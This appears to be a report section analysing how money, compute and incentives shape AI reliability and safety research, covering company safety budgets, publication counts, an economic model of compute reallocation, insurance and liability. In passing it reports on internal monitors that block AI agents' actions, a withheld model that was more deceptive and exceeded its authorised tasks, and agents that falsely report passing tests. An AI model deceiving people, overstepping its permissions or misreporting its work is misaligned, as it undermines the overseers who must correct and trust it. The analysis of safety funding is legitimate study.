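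Their best historical case is deep learning. Researchers worked out many of its central ideas between the 1950s and the 1980s, but could not use them at scale until the 2010s, when they had enough data and suitable chips that manufacturers had designed for video games. A funder who judged those ideas by their results in 1995 would have dropped them. Nuclear power is their example of the opposite outcome. Early military demand favoured a reactor design that was less suitable for civilian use, and the industry stayed with it.

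These examples show that narrowing can do harm, but not how often it does. Neglected ideas that later succeeded are remembered much better than the many that deserved neglect. Klinger and colleagues concede that they assumed the value of diversity instead of measuring it. They add that some of the variety in universities may come from inertia, or from academics who lack the skills or equipment to use better methods.

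Diversity would also fall in a healthy field that had found a method that works. Deep learning brought rapid advances in vision, speech and translation, and researchers who kept dividing their time equally among weaker methods would have wasted it. Researchers who share a method can also still study very different questions. Khanbayov and Kurban's list of topics to watch includes agents, step-by-step reasoning and retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. All three can involve language models, but each raises its own reliability problems.

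Another argument for convergence in reliability research is that people now depend on language models, so a study of how these models fail is likely to help more users than a study of a system nobody has deployed. The argument weakens if the failures come from the design itself. Klinger and colleagues cite evidence that deep learning systems generalise poorly beyond their training data. If further work on these systems cannot fix that, the field will need the alternatives it has been moving away from.

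Companies also give a great deal away. Academics everywhere use PyTorch and TensorFlow, programming tools developed by Meta and Google, and Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017. Many university experiments could not happen without these contributions, but they help researchers work on the companies' own methods more than on anything else. A free model released without its training code is also more useful for studying behaviour than for tracing a fault to its origin.

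Smaller models widen access further. Stanford HAI cites OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, a model from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI that matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters. Uploads to Hugging Face, a site where people share models, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025. Chesterman and Loy add that cheap AI tools can help researchers at poorer institutions with programming and statistics, although companies control the models behind many of these tools, and most of the tools work best in English.

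A university group can now train or alter a small model, change one thing at a time and watch the effect on its errors, which answers much of the complaint about compute. The group still has to find out whether the result holds for the largest models, and it may need a company's cooperation to do so.

### What would distinguish useful convergence from premature narrowing

Counts of papers cannot settle the dispute, because both explanations predict the same counts. Klinger and colleagues suggest following individual researchers who move to a company or start collaborating with one, to see whether their topics change. Such a study would need a comparison group of similar researchers who did neither. A better test would be a change in funding that had nothing to do with the science, such as a company closing a university grants programme to save money. If the researchers it had supported then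 went back to their earlier topics, the money had probably influenced what they studied.

It would also help to know why people left a topic. Suppose 50 university groups are using formal logic to check a model's answers, and five years later only five still are. The others may have run fair tests and found that the method missed most false statements, in which case researchers have learned about its limits. But if they left because reviewers wanted results on the newest language model, or because their students could not get jobs, nobody has learned whether the method works. Published papers rarely record why groups left. Some of the evidence is in grant agencies' files of rejected proposals, which the agencies could let researchers study in confidence.

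A more direct test would give a neglected approach the same resources as the dominant one. An idea can fail merely because it does not suit the chips available at the time, which Klinger and colleagues, following the computer scientist Sara Hooker, call a hardware lottery. A funder could pay teams to develop several methods for detecting false statements, with the same compute and time, and then compare the methods on errors that none of the teams had seen. If an extra million dollars improved a neglected method more than the popular one, too many people would be working on the popular one.

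Even a method that lost such a contest might be worth funding at a low level, as insurance. How much to spend depends on the minimum activity a topic needs to survive, which Klinger and colleagues say nobody has yet worked out for AI. The broad traditions outside deep learning are in no immediate danger. Stanford HAI counts about 11,500 papers on logic and reasoning in 2024 and 17,500 on evolutionary computation, which improves programs by variation and selection. A narrow speciality with three or four groups is at greater risk, because one retirement and one job offer from a company could end the work.

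## What AI companies spend on reliability and what they study

Companies run the largest models and can see how millions of people use them, so they could study many reliability problems that universities can't. But no large AI company publishes a budget for reliability research. There is no public figure for the share of staff who work on it at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Microsoft, and the best available number covers one week at one company.

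### What companies disclose

According to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety work. The share was 12% for research carried out by AI. Anthropic calls these figures conservative because it counted compute as capability work when it advanced safety and capability equally. Some research on hallucinations probably falls into that category, since a model that invents fewer facts is also more capable.

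Compute is a poor measure of some research. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes Anthropic's caveat that certain safety projects depend more on human expertise than on chips. Headcounts are also a flawed measure, because AI now does part of the researchers' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a system that can complete well-defined research tasks that take a skilled person a few days.

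*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) draws on Anthropic's filings for its stock-market listing, which report compute and infrastructure costs of $5.56 billion in the second quarter of 2026, four times the figure a year earlier. If research took between half and three-quarters of that, safety's 6% share of research compute would be about $170–250 million for the quarter. The four funders in the *ai safety funder bulletin* expect to grant an average of about $425 million a quarter in 2026, so one company's safety compute may cost around half as much as those grants, not counting salaries. This estimate could easily be wrong by a wide margin, because it applies data from a single July week to the previous quarter and assumes that every hour of computing costs the same.

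Anthropic wants other companies to publish similar figures. *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company's argument that compute is among the easiest research inputs to verify. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that it plans to let outside evaluators check such numbers from inside the company. Anthropic's own records are not ready for a strict audit. Gan points out that Anthropic plans its compute as a single pool and that the 6% figure is based on best-effort labels.

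In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that companies log the purpose and chip-hours of every computing job and publish the totals. They argue that extra auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to check capability research, which takes 66% of compute in one of their examples. But if the error is in percentage points, it could be as large as the whole safety share that Anthropic reported.

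In August 2026, OpenAI published a figure for the extra computing needed to monitor its most capable models for misbehaviour, which Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is computing added to the model runs being monitored, not a fifth of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers. Detectors that use little computing scan a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text, then pass suspicious cases to AI agents for closer examination. Most of this is an operating cost rather than research spending, although developing the detectors required research.

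### What became of OpenAI's 2023 promise

In July 2023 OpenAI promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team called Superalignment, which was to find ways of controlling AI systems much more intelligent than people. Because the amount was fixed, it would have shrunk as a share of OpenAI's total compute as the company added more. If capacity doubled every year and the team kept using a fifth of the 2023 capacity, its share would drop from 20% in the first year to 2.5% in the fourth.

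The team received much less computing power than the promise implied. Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the promised compute never arrived, citing people familiar with the team's work. According to Quartz, OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Tech Brew, summarising a 2026 New Yorker investigation, puts the team's share of computing power at about 1–2%, on the oldest hardware. These accounts rest largely on unnamed insiders, and no official record of the team's usage is public.

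The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into the wider research organisation (Goldman, 2024). Leike complained that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". By August, nearly half of the company's staff working on the safety of artificial general intelligence had left, according to Fortune's *Exodus at OpenAI* (2024).

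All of this happened during a boom, when OpenAI could raise money far faster than it could obtain chips. The company could not use any chip it gave the safety team to train the next model or serve ChatGPT's users. Rhodes-Kropf's claim that hot markets still fund everything that would have been funded before therefore did not hold for compute inside OpenAI.

A company can close a separate team and still continue its research. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, argued for moving the researchers out of their separate group, but acknowledged that critics had good reason to be sceptical. Researchers who sit beside the engineers training a model have a better chance of changing how it is trained. But once the team was gone, outsiders could no longer compare a named group's staff and compute with what the company had promised.

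### What companies publish

Published papers show more than budgets do about which problems companies study. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) identified 1,178 safety and reliability papers among 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and from six American universities: Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

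The researchers searched OpenAlex, an open database of academic papers, for terms such as "language model" and "transformer". They added papers and research posts from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, but not from Meta's. They then used OpenAI's language models to identify the safety and reliability papers from their titles and abstracts and sort them into eight categories, including alignment, testing and evaluation, and ethics and bias. The paper's total of 9,439 is exactly the sum of the 8,261 papers its table lists under "all generative AI" and the 1,178 safety papers, so either that row leaves out the safety papers or the total counts them twice.

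For most of the analysis, Strauss and colleagues divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions. If two of a paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, OpenAI got credit for half a paper. This reduced the sample to the equivalent of 1,527 company papers and 3,578 university papers. Google DeepMind accounts for 969 of the company papers, while OpenAI and Anthropic have only 64 and 62, so the results for companies are mostly results for Google.

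Safety and reliability made up 16% of the companies' papers and 12% of the universities'. The companies concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation, mostly studying models before their release. Universities did much more work on ethics and bias. As in the earlier citation studies, company papers drew more citations, averaging 78 each, compared with 22 for university papers.

The 16% comes from a count of papers, so it is a poor guide to spending. A company that publishes its safety research but keeps its training methods secret will look more committed to safety by its papers than by its spending. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute from a different period, so it can't be used to estimate the size of this distortion.

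Strauss and colleagues were more concerned about post-deployment research, the study of how a model behaves in real use. Suppose a hospital gives its doctors a model that answers medical questions. A pre-deployment test can measure how often the model is wrong on a fixed set of questions, but not whether tired doctors stop checking its answers or whether patients' real questions produce more errors than the test did. Researchers need records from the hospital or the AI company to find that out.

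Strauss and colleagues searched titles and abstracts for words connected with eight areas, including medicine, finance, misinformation and hallucinations, to see how often researchers studied risky uses. They found 67 company papers and 217 university papers, or 4% and 6% of each group's output respectively. These are shares of all generative AI research, including work on making models faster or more capable, not of safety research alone. Only six company papers concerned behavioural risks such as persuasion or sycophancy (a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear). No paper from either group covered addiction to chatbots or relationships with them.

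Companies have the data for such studies, but publishing the results could help a plaintiff or a competitor. Anthropic, for instance, uses a monitor to screen the actions of the AI agents it uses internally. In August 2026, those agents made more than a billion decisions, and the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of them, or more than 21,000 actions. An outside researcher would want to know what the agents were trying to do and how many bad actions the monitor missed.

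Strauss and colleagues propose graded access to such records. Approved academics would receive limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Legal protection would encourage companies to take part. The proposal addresses a real obstacle, but it would not make companies study the records themselves.

### Whether companies neglect hallucinations

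The paper's summary lists hallucinations among the "significant research gaps", but its data only partly support this. The table shows the author-adjusted number of papers in each area, with shares calculated from the totals of 1,527 and 3,578.

| Area in Strauss and colleagues | Company papers | Share | University papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, including hallucinations | 24 | 1.6% | 28 | 0.8% |
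| Medicine | 9 | 0.6% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Finance | 9 | 0.6% | 36 | 1.0% |
| Misinformation | 8 | 0.5% | 53 | 1.5% |
| Disclosure and auditing | 7 | 0.5% | 15 | 0.4% |
| Behavioural risks | 6 | 0.4% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Advertising and hiring | 5 | 0.3% | 16 | 0.4% |
| Copyright | 2 | 0.1% | 3 | 0.1% |

Accuracy is by far the companies' largest research area, and it makes up twice the share of their output that it does at universities. At the universities' rate, companies would have published about 12 papers on it instead of 24. The other seven areas together make up about 3% of the companies' output, compared with more than 5% at universities. Companies seem to neglect many of the risks on the list, but not hallucinations.

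AI companies have a stronger incentive to fix errors that customers notice than other problems. Misinformation mostly harms people who are not customers, and an addictive chatbot may even bring in more revenue.

The evidence is weak, though. A difference this large would arise by chance about once in a hundred times if these were independent whole papers, but they are fractions of papers found by a keyword search. The accuracy search looked for hallucinations, coding errors, coding inaccuracy, factual inaccuracy and factual error, so it could have missed papers that instead use terms such as "factuality", "faithfulness", "truthfulness" and "calibration". If it missed the equivalent of 28 more university papers than company papers, the two shares would be about equal. The category also combines hallucination detection with attempts to prevent false statements, and with errors in computer code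 that may be unrelated to either.

Unpublished work could shift the comparison in the other direction. A company with a good way of reducing hallucinations has a commercial reason to keep it secret. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, the documents released with a new model to report its test results, where companies often publish hallucination rates. Companies have therefore almost certainly done more work on hallucinations than the 24 papers show, but nobody outside the companies knows how much more.

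Companies may not be doing enough, even though their share is larger than that of universities. Twenty-four papers in just over five years is very few for one of the best-known faults of a product that people use every day. Strauss and colleagues do not estimate how much research would be enough, and a count of papers could not provide that estimate.

### How products change the research

Strauss and colleagues blame the gaps on commercial incentives and on a philosophy that stresses unlikely but catastrophic risks from the models themselves. There is some tension between these explanations. Part of their complaint is that companies study hypothetical dangers in the laboratory and overlook the products people already use, which reverses the usual criticism of the boom, that companies drop long-term questions to work on products.

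Alignment research is hard to classify as either commercial or long-term research. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers was a safety technique, but it also made chatbots pleasant enough to sell. Strauss and colleagues accept that applied alignment research helped make Anthropic's and OpenAI's products prominent. Counting alignment as long-term research would therefore miss much of its commercial value.

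There is better evidence that products have changed how companies organise and publish research. Google DeepMind was once almost entirely a research laboratory and now also develops Gemini, Google's main AI model. It published far less research on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023. Strauss and colleagues cite reporting that it may be holding papers back for competitive reasons.

Companies restrict even the evidence behind safety assessments. When the non-profit evaluator METR examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. In ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam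 McCandlish says the company removed the material because it was commercially sensitive and because it might have shown others how to go faster. The second reason is a safety argument for secrecy, and it may well be right.

Research that a company keeps secret can still be long-term. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded what it has available. Gan infers that the company sells less compute than customers would buy because it values a unit of research compute more than the revenue that unit would earn. It thus gives up current income for later results. But Anthropic's figures suggest that most of the compute it reserves for research goes to making models more capable.

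Safety tests can also have more force when they are applied to products. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's safety chief, said the model fell short of OpenAI's standards in alignment tests. According to The Wall Street Journal, it was more deceptive and had more trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Gan reports that Anthropic's listing documents also describe delayed releases and limits on the early availability of models while safety measures caught up.

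Holding back a finished model is stronger evidence of commitment than publishing a principle, because the company gives up sales and may lose customers to a rival. It is less clear whether OpenAI was motivated by safety or reputation. Businesses don't want an agent that lies about its work or exceeds its permissions, and a bad release could have hurt the company more than a late one. With either motive, the tests had consequences because OpenAI had a product to hold back.

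The delay was short, however, and OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Research that helps a company ship a safer model within weeks has a clear commercial return. The case is weak evidence of whether OpenAI would pay for years of work on a problem that no release depends on.

### Where more compute for safety could come from

Because compute is scarce, a company that gives more of it to safety has to take it from something else. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models the choice between taking it from customers, which would reduce service, and taking it from capability research, which would delay better models. The danger in Gan's model is a permanent loss of human control over AI, so the analysis is more about alignment and control than everyday errors.

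In Gan's model, an AI company initially gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Its total compute doubles every six months. At full speed, the company takes 18 months to go from AI that can automate programming to AI that outperforms top human experts, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Both figures are assumptions that the model does not confirm.

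The speed of capability research depends on the square root of its compute. If its share is halved, it runs at 71% of its former pace. The end of the period then comes only 4.1 months later, because total compute keeps growing. At any moment, the risk of catastrophe per month is:

risk = (state risk + step risk × speed of progress) × *e*^(−safety knowledge)

State risk comes from having a dangerous model in use, so it builds up month by month. Step risk comes from training a stronger model, and its total depends on how far capability advances rather than how quickly. Safety research adds to the stock of knowledge, and each increase of about 0.69 in that stock halves all later risk. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, while the other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Doubling that share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by only about a fifth.

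A regulator chooses the split that makes catastrophe least likely, subject to two limits. In the main case, customers may lose at most 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period, and no new level of capability may arrive more than 12 months late.

Gan's first proposition compares how risk changes when a company takes compute for safety research from capability research or from customers. The compute adds the same amount to safety research either way. Taking it from capability research also gives safety researchers more time before each stronger model appears, but it exposes the company to its current model for longer. With Gan's baseline numbers, the extra time matters more, and compute taken from capability research cuts risk by 25% more than compute taken from customers. This advantage would reverse if safety research were less than about a sixth as productive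 as Gan assumes.

The second proposition adds the cost to customers. Slower research makes them wait for better models, and also for the compute that capability research will release when it finishes. Gan assumes that the value of a service rises with the square root of the compute behind it, so the jump in value at the end of the period is:

finishing premium = √(customers' share afterwards ÷ their share just before) − 1

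If customers give up as much compute as the main limit allows, safety's share rises to 14.8% and their own falls to 35.2%. If they can use all the compute that capability research later releases, their share then jumps to 95% and the premium is 64%. If they can use none of it, their share returns to 45% and the premium is 13%. Capability research is the better source of extra safety compute when the premium is below 34%. Customers should therefore supply that compute if they can use all of what is later released, and capability research should also contribute if they can use none of it.

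Under the third proposition, the case for taking resources from capability research rather than from customers grows with the size of the transfer, provided that slowing the research still reduces risk enough. This is because each further unit taken from customers hurts them more when they have less left. In Gan's calculations, capability research becomes the better source even in the first case once the permitted loss of services passes about 30%.

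The fourth proposition is that, under the baseline assumptions, safety compute should be highest at the start, relative to what customers receive. Early knowledge protects against more of the future risk, and customers lose less early on because models are weaker and total compute is smaller. A constant safety share of 14.8% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 58%. If the regulator keeps the total loss to customers the same but concentrates it in the early months, the chance falls to 51%.

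Gan then applies the model to Anthropic. When capability research uses more than about 64% of compute, taking a little away causes so little delay that it is the better source, however much compute customers can use. Anthropic's accounts imply that at least 62% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers in 2025, and at least 73% in the first half of 2026. From the 73% figure, Gan concludes that the compute should come from capability research. But that figure also includes free users, internal use and safety work, so capability research's share could still be below 64%.

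The answer also depends on assumptions that nobody has measured well, such as how quickly extra service loses value to customers. More importantly for the investment cycle, total compute in the model grows along a fixed path. Gan does not ask what a company would cut first if investors withdrew and it could no longer pay for its planned chips.

Work that improves safety and capability together complicates the choice. If the regulator has to fix the shares before anyone knows how productive safety research will be, that uncertainty adds at most 0.15 percentage points to the chance of catastrophe at the main limit in the cases Gan tested. Not knowing whether the research will also speed up capability adds up to 5.9 points. If it does, customers lose less than expected, and the regulator could have required more safety research. Research on hallucinations may have this double effect, since a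 method that helps a model recognise what it does not know can also make the model more useful. A company or regulator that ignored the gain in capability would set aside too little for such research.

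## What makes a reliability problem worth paying for

A funder that expects a return will usually pay for reliability research when failures cost it money, it can measure progress, it keeps enough of the benefit to cover the cost, and the results arrive soon enough to affect its business.

An airline has good reason to pay for a more reliable chatbot. In 2022 the chatbot on Air Canada's website told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. Two years later a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. That is a small sum, but every wrong answer of this kind exposes the airline to another claim. Staff can check a sample of answers against the written policy, and the airline can see the effect of a correction within weeks. It also keeps any money it saves by preventing errors.

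Many reliability problems fail at least one condition. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists among recent failures a New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice. A shop owner who follows such advice may pay a fine, while the chatbot's developer may pay nothing. A company can count how often an agent falsely reports that all its tests passed, but there is no agreed test of what causes these false reports, so a funder can't easily tell whether research into the cause is making progress.

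A company that publishes a better way to detect false statements bears the whole cost, and its rivals can use the method for free. Timing can also be an obstacle, since a hospital that wants to know whether doctors stop checking a model after two years of good answers has to wait two years to find out.

The cost of a failure also depends on how people use the model. Rabanser and colleagues point out that coding assistants spread widely despite imperfect reliability because programmers review their work. An agent that issues refunds unattended has no such check. As companies hand more work to agents, they should become more willing to pay for reliability, even if the agents' error rate stays the same.

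### When the model's maker and its user are different companies

Most businesses buy access to an AI model instead of building one, so either the provider or the customer could pay to reduce its errors. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a market with one provider and several competing customers. In its example, the customers are travel agencies whose chatbot might give unqualified legal advice about a cancelled booking. The economic model covers ordinary errors like this one, which become predictably rarer as training data grows, but not catastrophes.

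The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much safety training data to collect.
2. Each customer negotiates its access fee with the provider.
3. Each customer decides how much further safety training to do with its own data.
4. The customers decide how much to produce, and compete for buyers.

A customer's cost per unit of output is:

*c* = *a* + *b*/*n*^*β*

Here *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* sets how expensive the remaining errors are, and *β* sets how quickly more data reduces them. If *a* is $10, *b* is $4 and *β* is 0.5, the cost is $14 with one unit of data, $12 with four and $11 with 16. With that *β*, halving the cost of errors takes four times as much data.

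The customer's own data counts in full towards *n* because it fits the customer's business. The provider's data helps every customer at once but is less relevant to each, so Tsoy raises its quantity to a power *ρ* between 0 and 1. If *ρ* is 0.5, 100 units of the provider's data help a customer as much as 10 units of the customer's own.

The access fee splits the gain from using the model between the customer and the provider. If the two have equal bargaining power and the customer pays a flat subscription on top of running costs, the provider gets half of that gain. The provider therefore profits from a safer model even if nobody blames the provider for accidents. However, it has already paid for its safety work by the time it negotiates the fee, so the customer has no need to reimburse it.

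**Why customers may invest more than is best for industry profit.** A travel agency with fewer chatbot errors has lower costs, so it can win bookings from other agencies. It counts those bookings as a gain, although the industry as a whole has gained nothing from the switch. In Tsoy's equations, a cost reduction is worth more to the agency that makes it than to the industry by this factor:

(2 + *γ*(*m* − 2)) / (2 − *γ*)

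Here *m* is the number of competitors and *γ* runs from 0 for unrelated products to 1 for identical ones. The factor is 1.33 for two agencies with *γ* at 0.5, and 3.7 for five agencies with *γ* at 0.8. With *β* at 0.5, the five agencies would each aim for about 2.4 times the amount of safety data that would maximise the industry's combined profit.

That does not make their chatbots too safe. Tsoy also calculates what is best for the companies and their buyers together. By that standard, the five agencies still invest too much, but the two agencies invest too little. Even this broader measure leaves out harm to the public that the companies don't pay for. Adding competitors also reduces profits, which lowers the amount of safety data each customer aims for.

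The provider may invest too little in reliability because it captures only part of the savings. In a simplified example, a $12 million fix would save two customers $10 million each. The provider would capture half of the $20 million total, which is less than the fix costs, so it does not make the fix. Neither customer would pay for it alone. If both agreed beforehand to pay $6 million each and keep their savings, each would come out $4 million ahead, but in Tsoy's model each customer negotiates separately and only after the provider has decided.

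In the full model, the provider can choose any amount of data. With equal bargaining power, flat subscriptions and *ρ* at 0.5, it collects a quarter of the amount that would be best for the industry, as long as customers still do some training of their own. Customers make up the difference, so the finished chatbots are no less reliable, but each customer wastefully pays for work that the provider could have done once for everyone. If the provider collects enough data that customers do no training of their own, any shortfall from the industry's best amount makes the chatbots less reliable.

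Tsoy does not test these results against data. They assume that the customers are alike, that AI lowers their costs only modestly, and that safety training never makes a model less useful. The results are more useful for identifying which side has too little incentive than for estimating the shortfall in dollars.

### Measurement as a way to raise money

A funder may also hold back because it can't tell good research from a good sales pitch. In the 1980s DARPA, the US military's research agency, addressed this problem in speech recognition by making research teams compete on the same test. Koch and Peterson (2024) document this history in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, using interviews and archives.

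From the 1960s, DARPA gave leading AI laboratories $2–3 million a year with few conditions. Its managers often lacked the expertise to judge the results, and researchers avoided embarrassing one another in front of the agency, so some managers watched how other grant holders reacted to talks at review meetings. Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for turning water into gasoline. Funding for the field largely disappeared until the mid-1980s, when AI as a whole was also losing its backers.

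In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA programme manager with a small budget, proposed a contest. Teams would transcribe recordings their systems had never processed, and the team with the most correct words would win the grant. Every team had to share its methods. Years of argument had not settled whether statistical systems or hand-written rules were better. Charles Wayne, another manager, ran the first contest in 1987, and a statistical system from the company BBN narrowly beat a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University. The next year, with five more teams, the statistical approach won clearly.

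*Datasets*, a chapter of an online textbook on fairness in machine learning, credits the idea to Wayne instead. It quotes the language researcher Kenneth Church, who wrote that funding could start because the project was "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and continue because funders could measure progress. Researchers had complained about two tests a year, but they were soon testing themselves every hour.

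DARPA already wanted speech recognition and built the test itself, so this case does not show that a good test attracts money to a problem nobody wanted to fund. The test did help a manager with a small budget defend and continue the spending.

A reliability problem with a good test may have its greatest advantage in a downturn. DARPA required little measurement of the research it funded when money was plentiful, and introduced strict measurement when money was scarce. The neolabs of 2026, which raise billions without agreed milestones, look more like the earlier period.

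### What the metric leaves out

When funding depends on a score, researchers work to raise that score. DARPA's speech recognition contests counted correctly transcribed words, regardless of how much each word mattered to the meaning. TIMIT, a speech dataset that DARPA funded, contained recordings of 630 people, of whom 578 were white and 70% were men. A system could do well on these recordings and still fail many other speakers. *Datasets* reports that early speech recognition had significant racial and demographic biases, and that today's systems still perform unequally.

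Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarks also narrowed the choice of methods. When journals and conferences treat a record score as the main sign of progress, the safest career choice is to make small improvements to the current best system. Koch and Peterson searched 90,000 papers from 1993 to 2018 for five approaches to AI and found that deep learning took off in 2013, while work on the others stagnated. *Position* (2026) makes a similar complaint about current research and adds that the choice of test can affect which method wins.

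Benchmarks alone cannot explain the narrowing. Many methods flourished alongside them in the 1990s and 2000s, partly because reviewers also valued theory and efficient use of data, and partly because no method could yet exploit enormous computers. Koch and Peterson attribute much of deep learning's takeover to better chips, larger datasets and money from big technology companies.

A precise score can also mislead a funder about quality. R-Judge is a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' actions and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its headline score, called F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. Of the 571 records, 52.7% are unsafe. A program that always answers "unsafe" catches all of them, and 52.7% of its warnings are correct, so its score is:

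F1 = (2 × 0.527) / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found in *Safety, or Just Capability?* that a program with no judgement gets a higher F1 score than five of the 21 real models they tested, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A funder that paid by F1 alone would have preferred that program to those five models. Publishing how many safe records each model wrongly flags would expose the problem at almost no cost.

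### How training from human feedback became product engineering

Companies can adopt a safety method quickly when it meets all four conditions. The clearest case is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second rates highly.

Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, as a way to teach a system goals that are hard to write down as rules. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. OpenAI used the method in ChatGPT later that year. In 2026 Tsoy listed it among the ordinary investments a provider or its customer might make to stop a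 chatbot from giving unqualified advice.

Companies had several reasons to pay for training models on human ratings. Bad answers drive customers away, and developers can track progress by measuring how often raters prefer a model's answers. The method is public, but a company can keep its ratings and trained model private. New ratings can also change a product within weeks.

Its success makes it harder to say how much of the work still counts as safety research. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) note that critics call it "business alignment", because much of what people rate is skill at commercial tasks such as summarising and writing code. They also found that models' rankings on two tests of human preference largely matched their rankings on general ability, with correlations of 62% and 79%.

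Commercial adoption also favoured the qualities that raters could see. A person comparing two answers cannot tell from them how well calibrated the model is. Ren and colleagues found that calibration error was on average 11.5% larger in chat models than in base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into assistants. The comparison does not isolate the effect of human feedback, because chat models differ from base models in other ways too. Even so, it suggests that a method can improve a product while making one part of its reliability worse.

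### Liability and insurance

Courts can make a company pay for harm that would otherwise fall on someone else, as the tribunal did with Air Canada. The threat is weaker when the company can protect itself with a warning. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a radio host sued after ChatGPT generated a false claim, in response to a journalist, that the host had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the journalist had not believed the claim and OpenAI had warned users that its model could make mistakes. A warning costs far less than a more accurate model, so such rulings give companies little reason to fund research on hallucinations.

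Other cases concern harm to users rather than false statements about third parties. In August 2025 the parents of a California teenager sued OpenAI over his suicide. In January 2026 Google and Character.AI, a chatbot company, agreed to settle several suits by families who said that chatbots had harmed their children. A settlement costs the company money, but other developers cannot learn from it what level of care a court would require.

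Whether the law holds the provider or its customer responsible may matter less than one would expect. In an extension of Tsoy's model, when a regulator moves part of the customers' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match and nobody's investment in safety changes. Adding new liability makes each error more expensive, which encourages investment, but it also makes the whole business less profitable, which discourages it. Investment rises if training can prevent most of the errors concerned.

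That analysis assumes that companies can pay for the damage they cause. Suppose a start-up with $50 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident that does $500 million of harm. A $1 million precaution would halve the chance and so prevent $2.5 million of expected harm. But the start-up can lose no more than its $50 million (lawyers call such a company judgment-proof), so the precaution would reduce its own expected loss by only $250,000, and it has no financial reason to spend the $1 million.

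Compulsory insurance could change the start-up's decision. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, full cover would cost about $5 million a year without the precaution and $2.5 million with it, so the $1 million precaution would pay for itself. This works only if the insurer can verify the precaution and lowers the premium to match. Insurance also creates moral hazard, where a company takes less care because someone else will pay for its accidents.

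*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when the first effect outweighs the second. Insurers can charge more for riskier behaviour, make customers bear part of each loss, inspect their practices or refuse to cover them. In other industries, insurers have also funded safety research and spread good practice. In some markets, though, they have underpriced risks to win business or rewarded customers for superficial compliance.

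Trout expects insurance to reduce harm most for catastrophes that hit people who are not the company's customers. It adds less for small product failures, which customers already punish by leaving, so it is a poor tool for reducing everyday hallucinations. Trout recommends that governments make catastrophe insurance mandatory for the largest AI developers and encourage a specialist insurer, ideally one the developers own jointly. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in this conclusion, though the article says the company did not fund the research.

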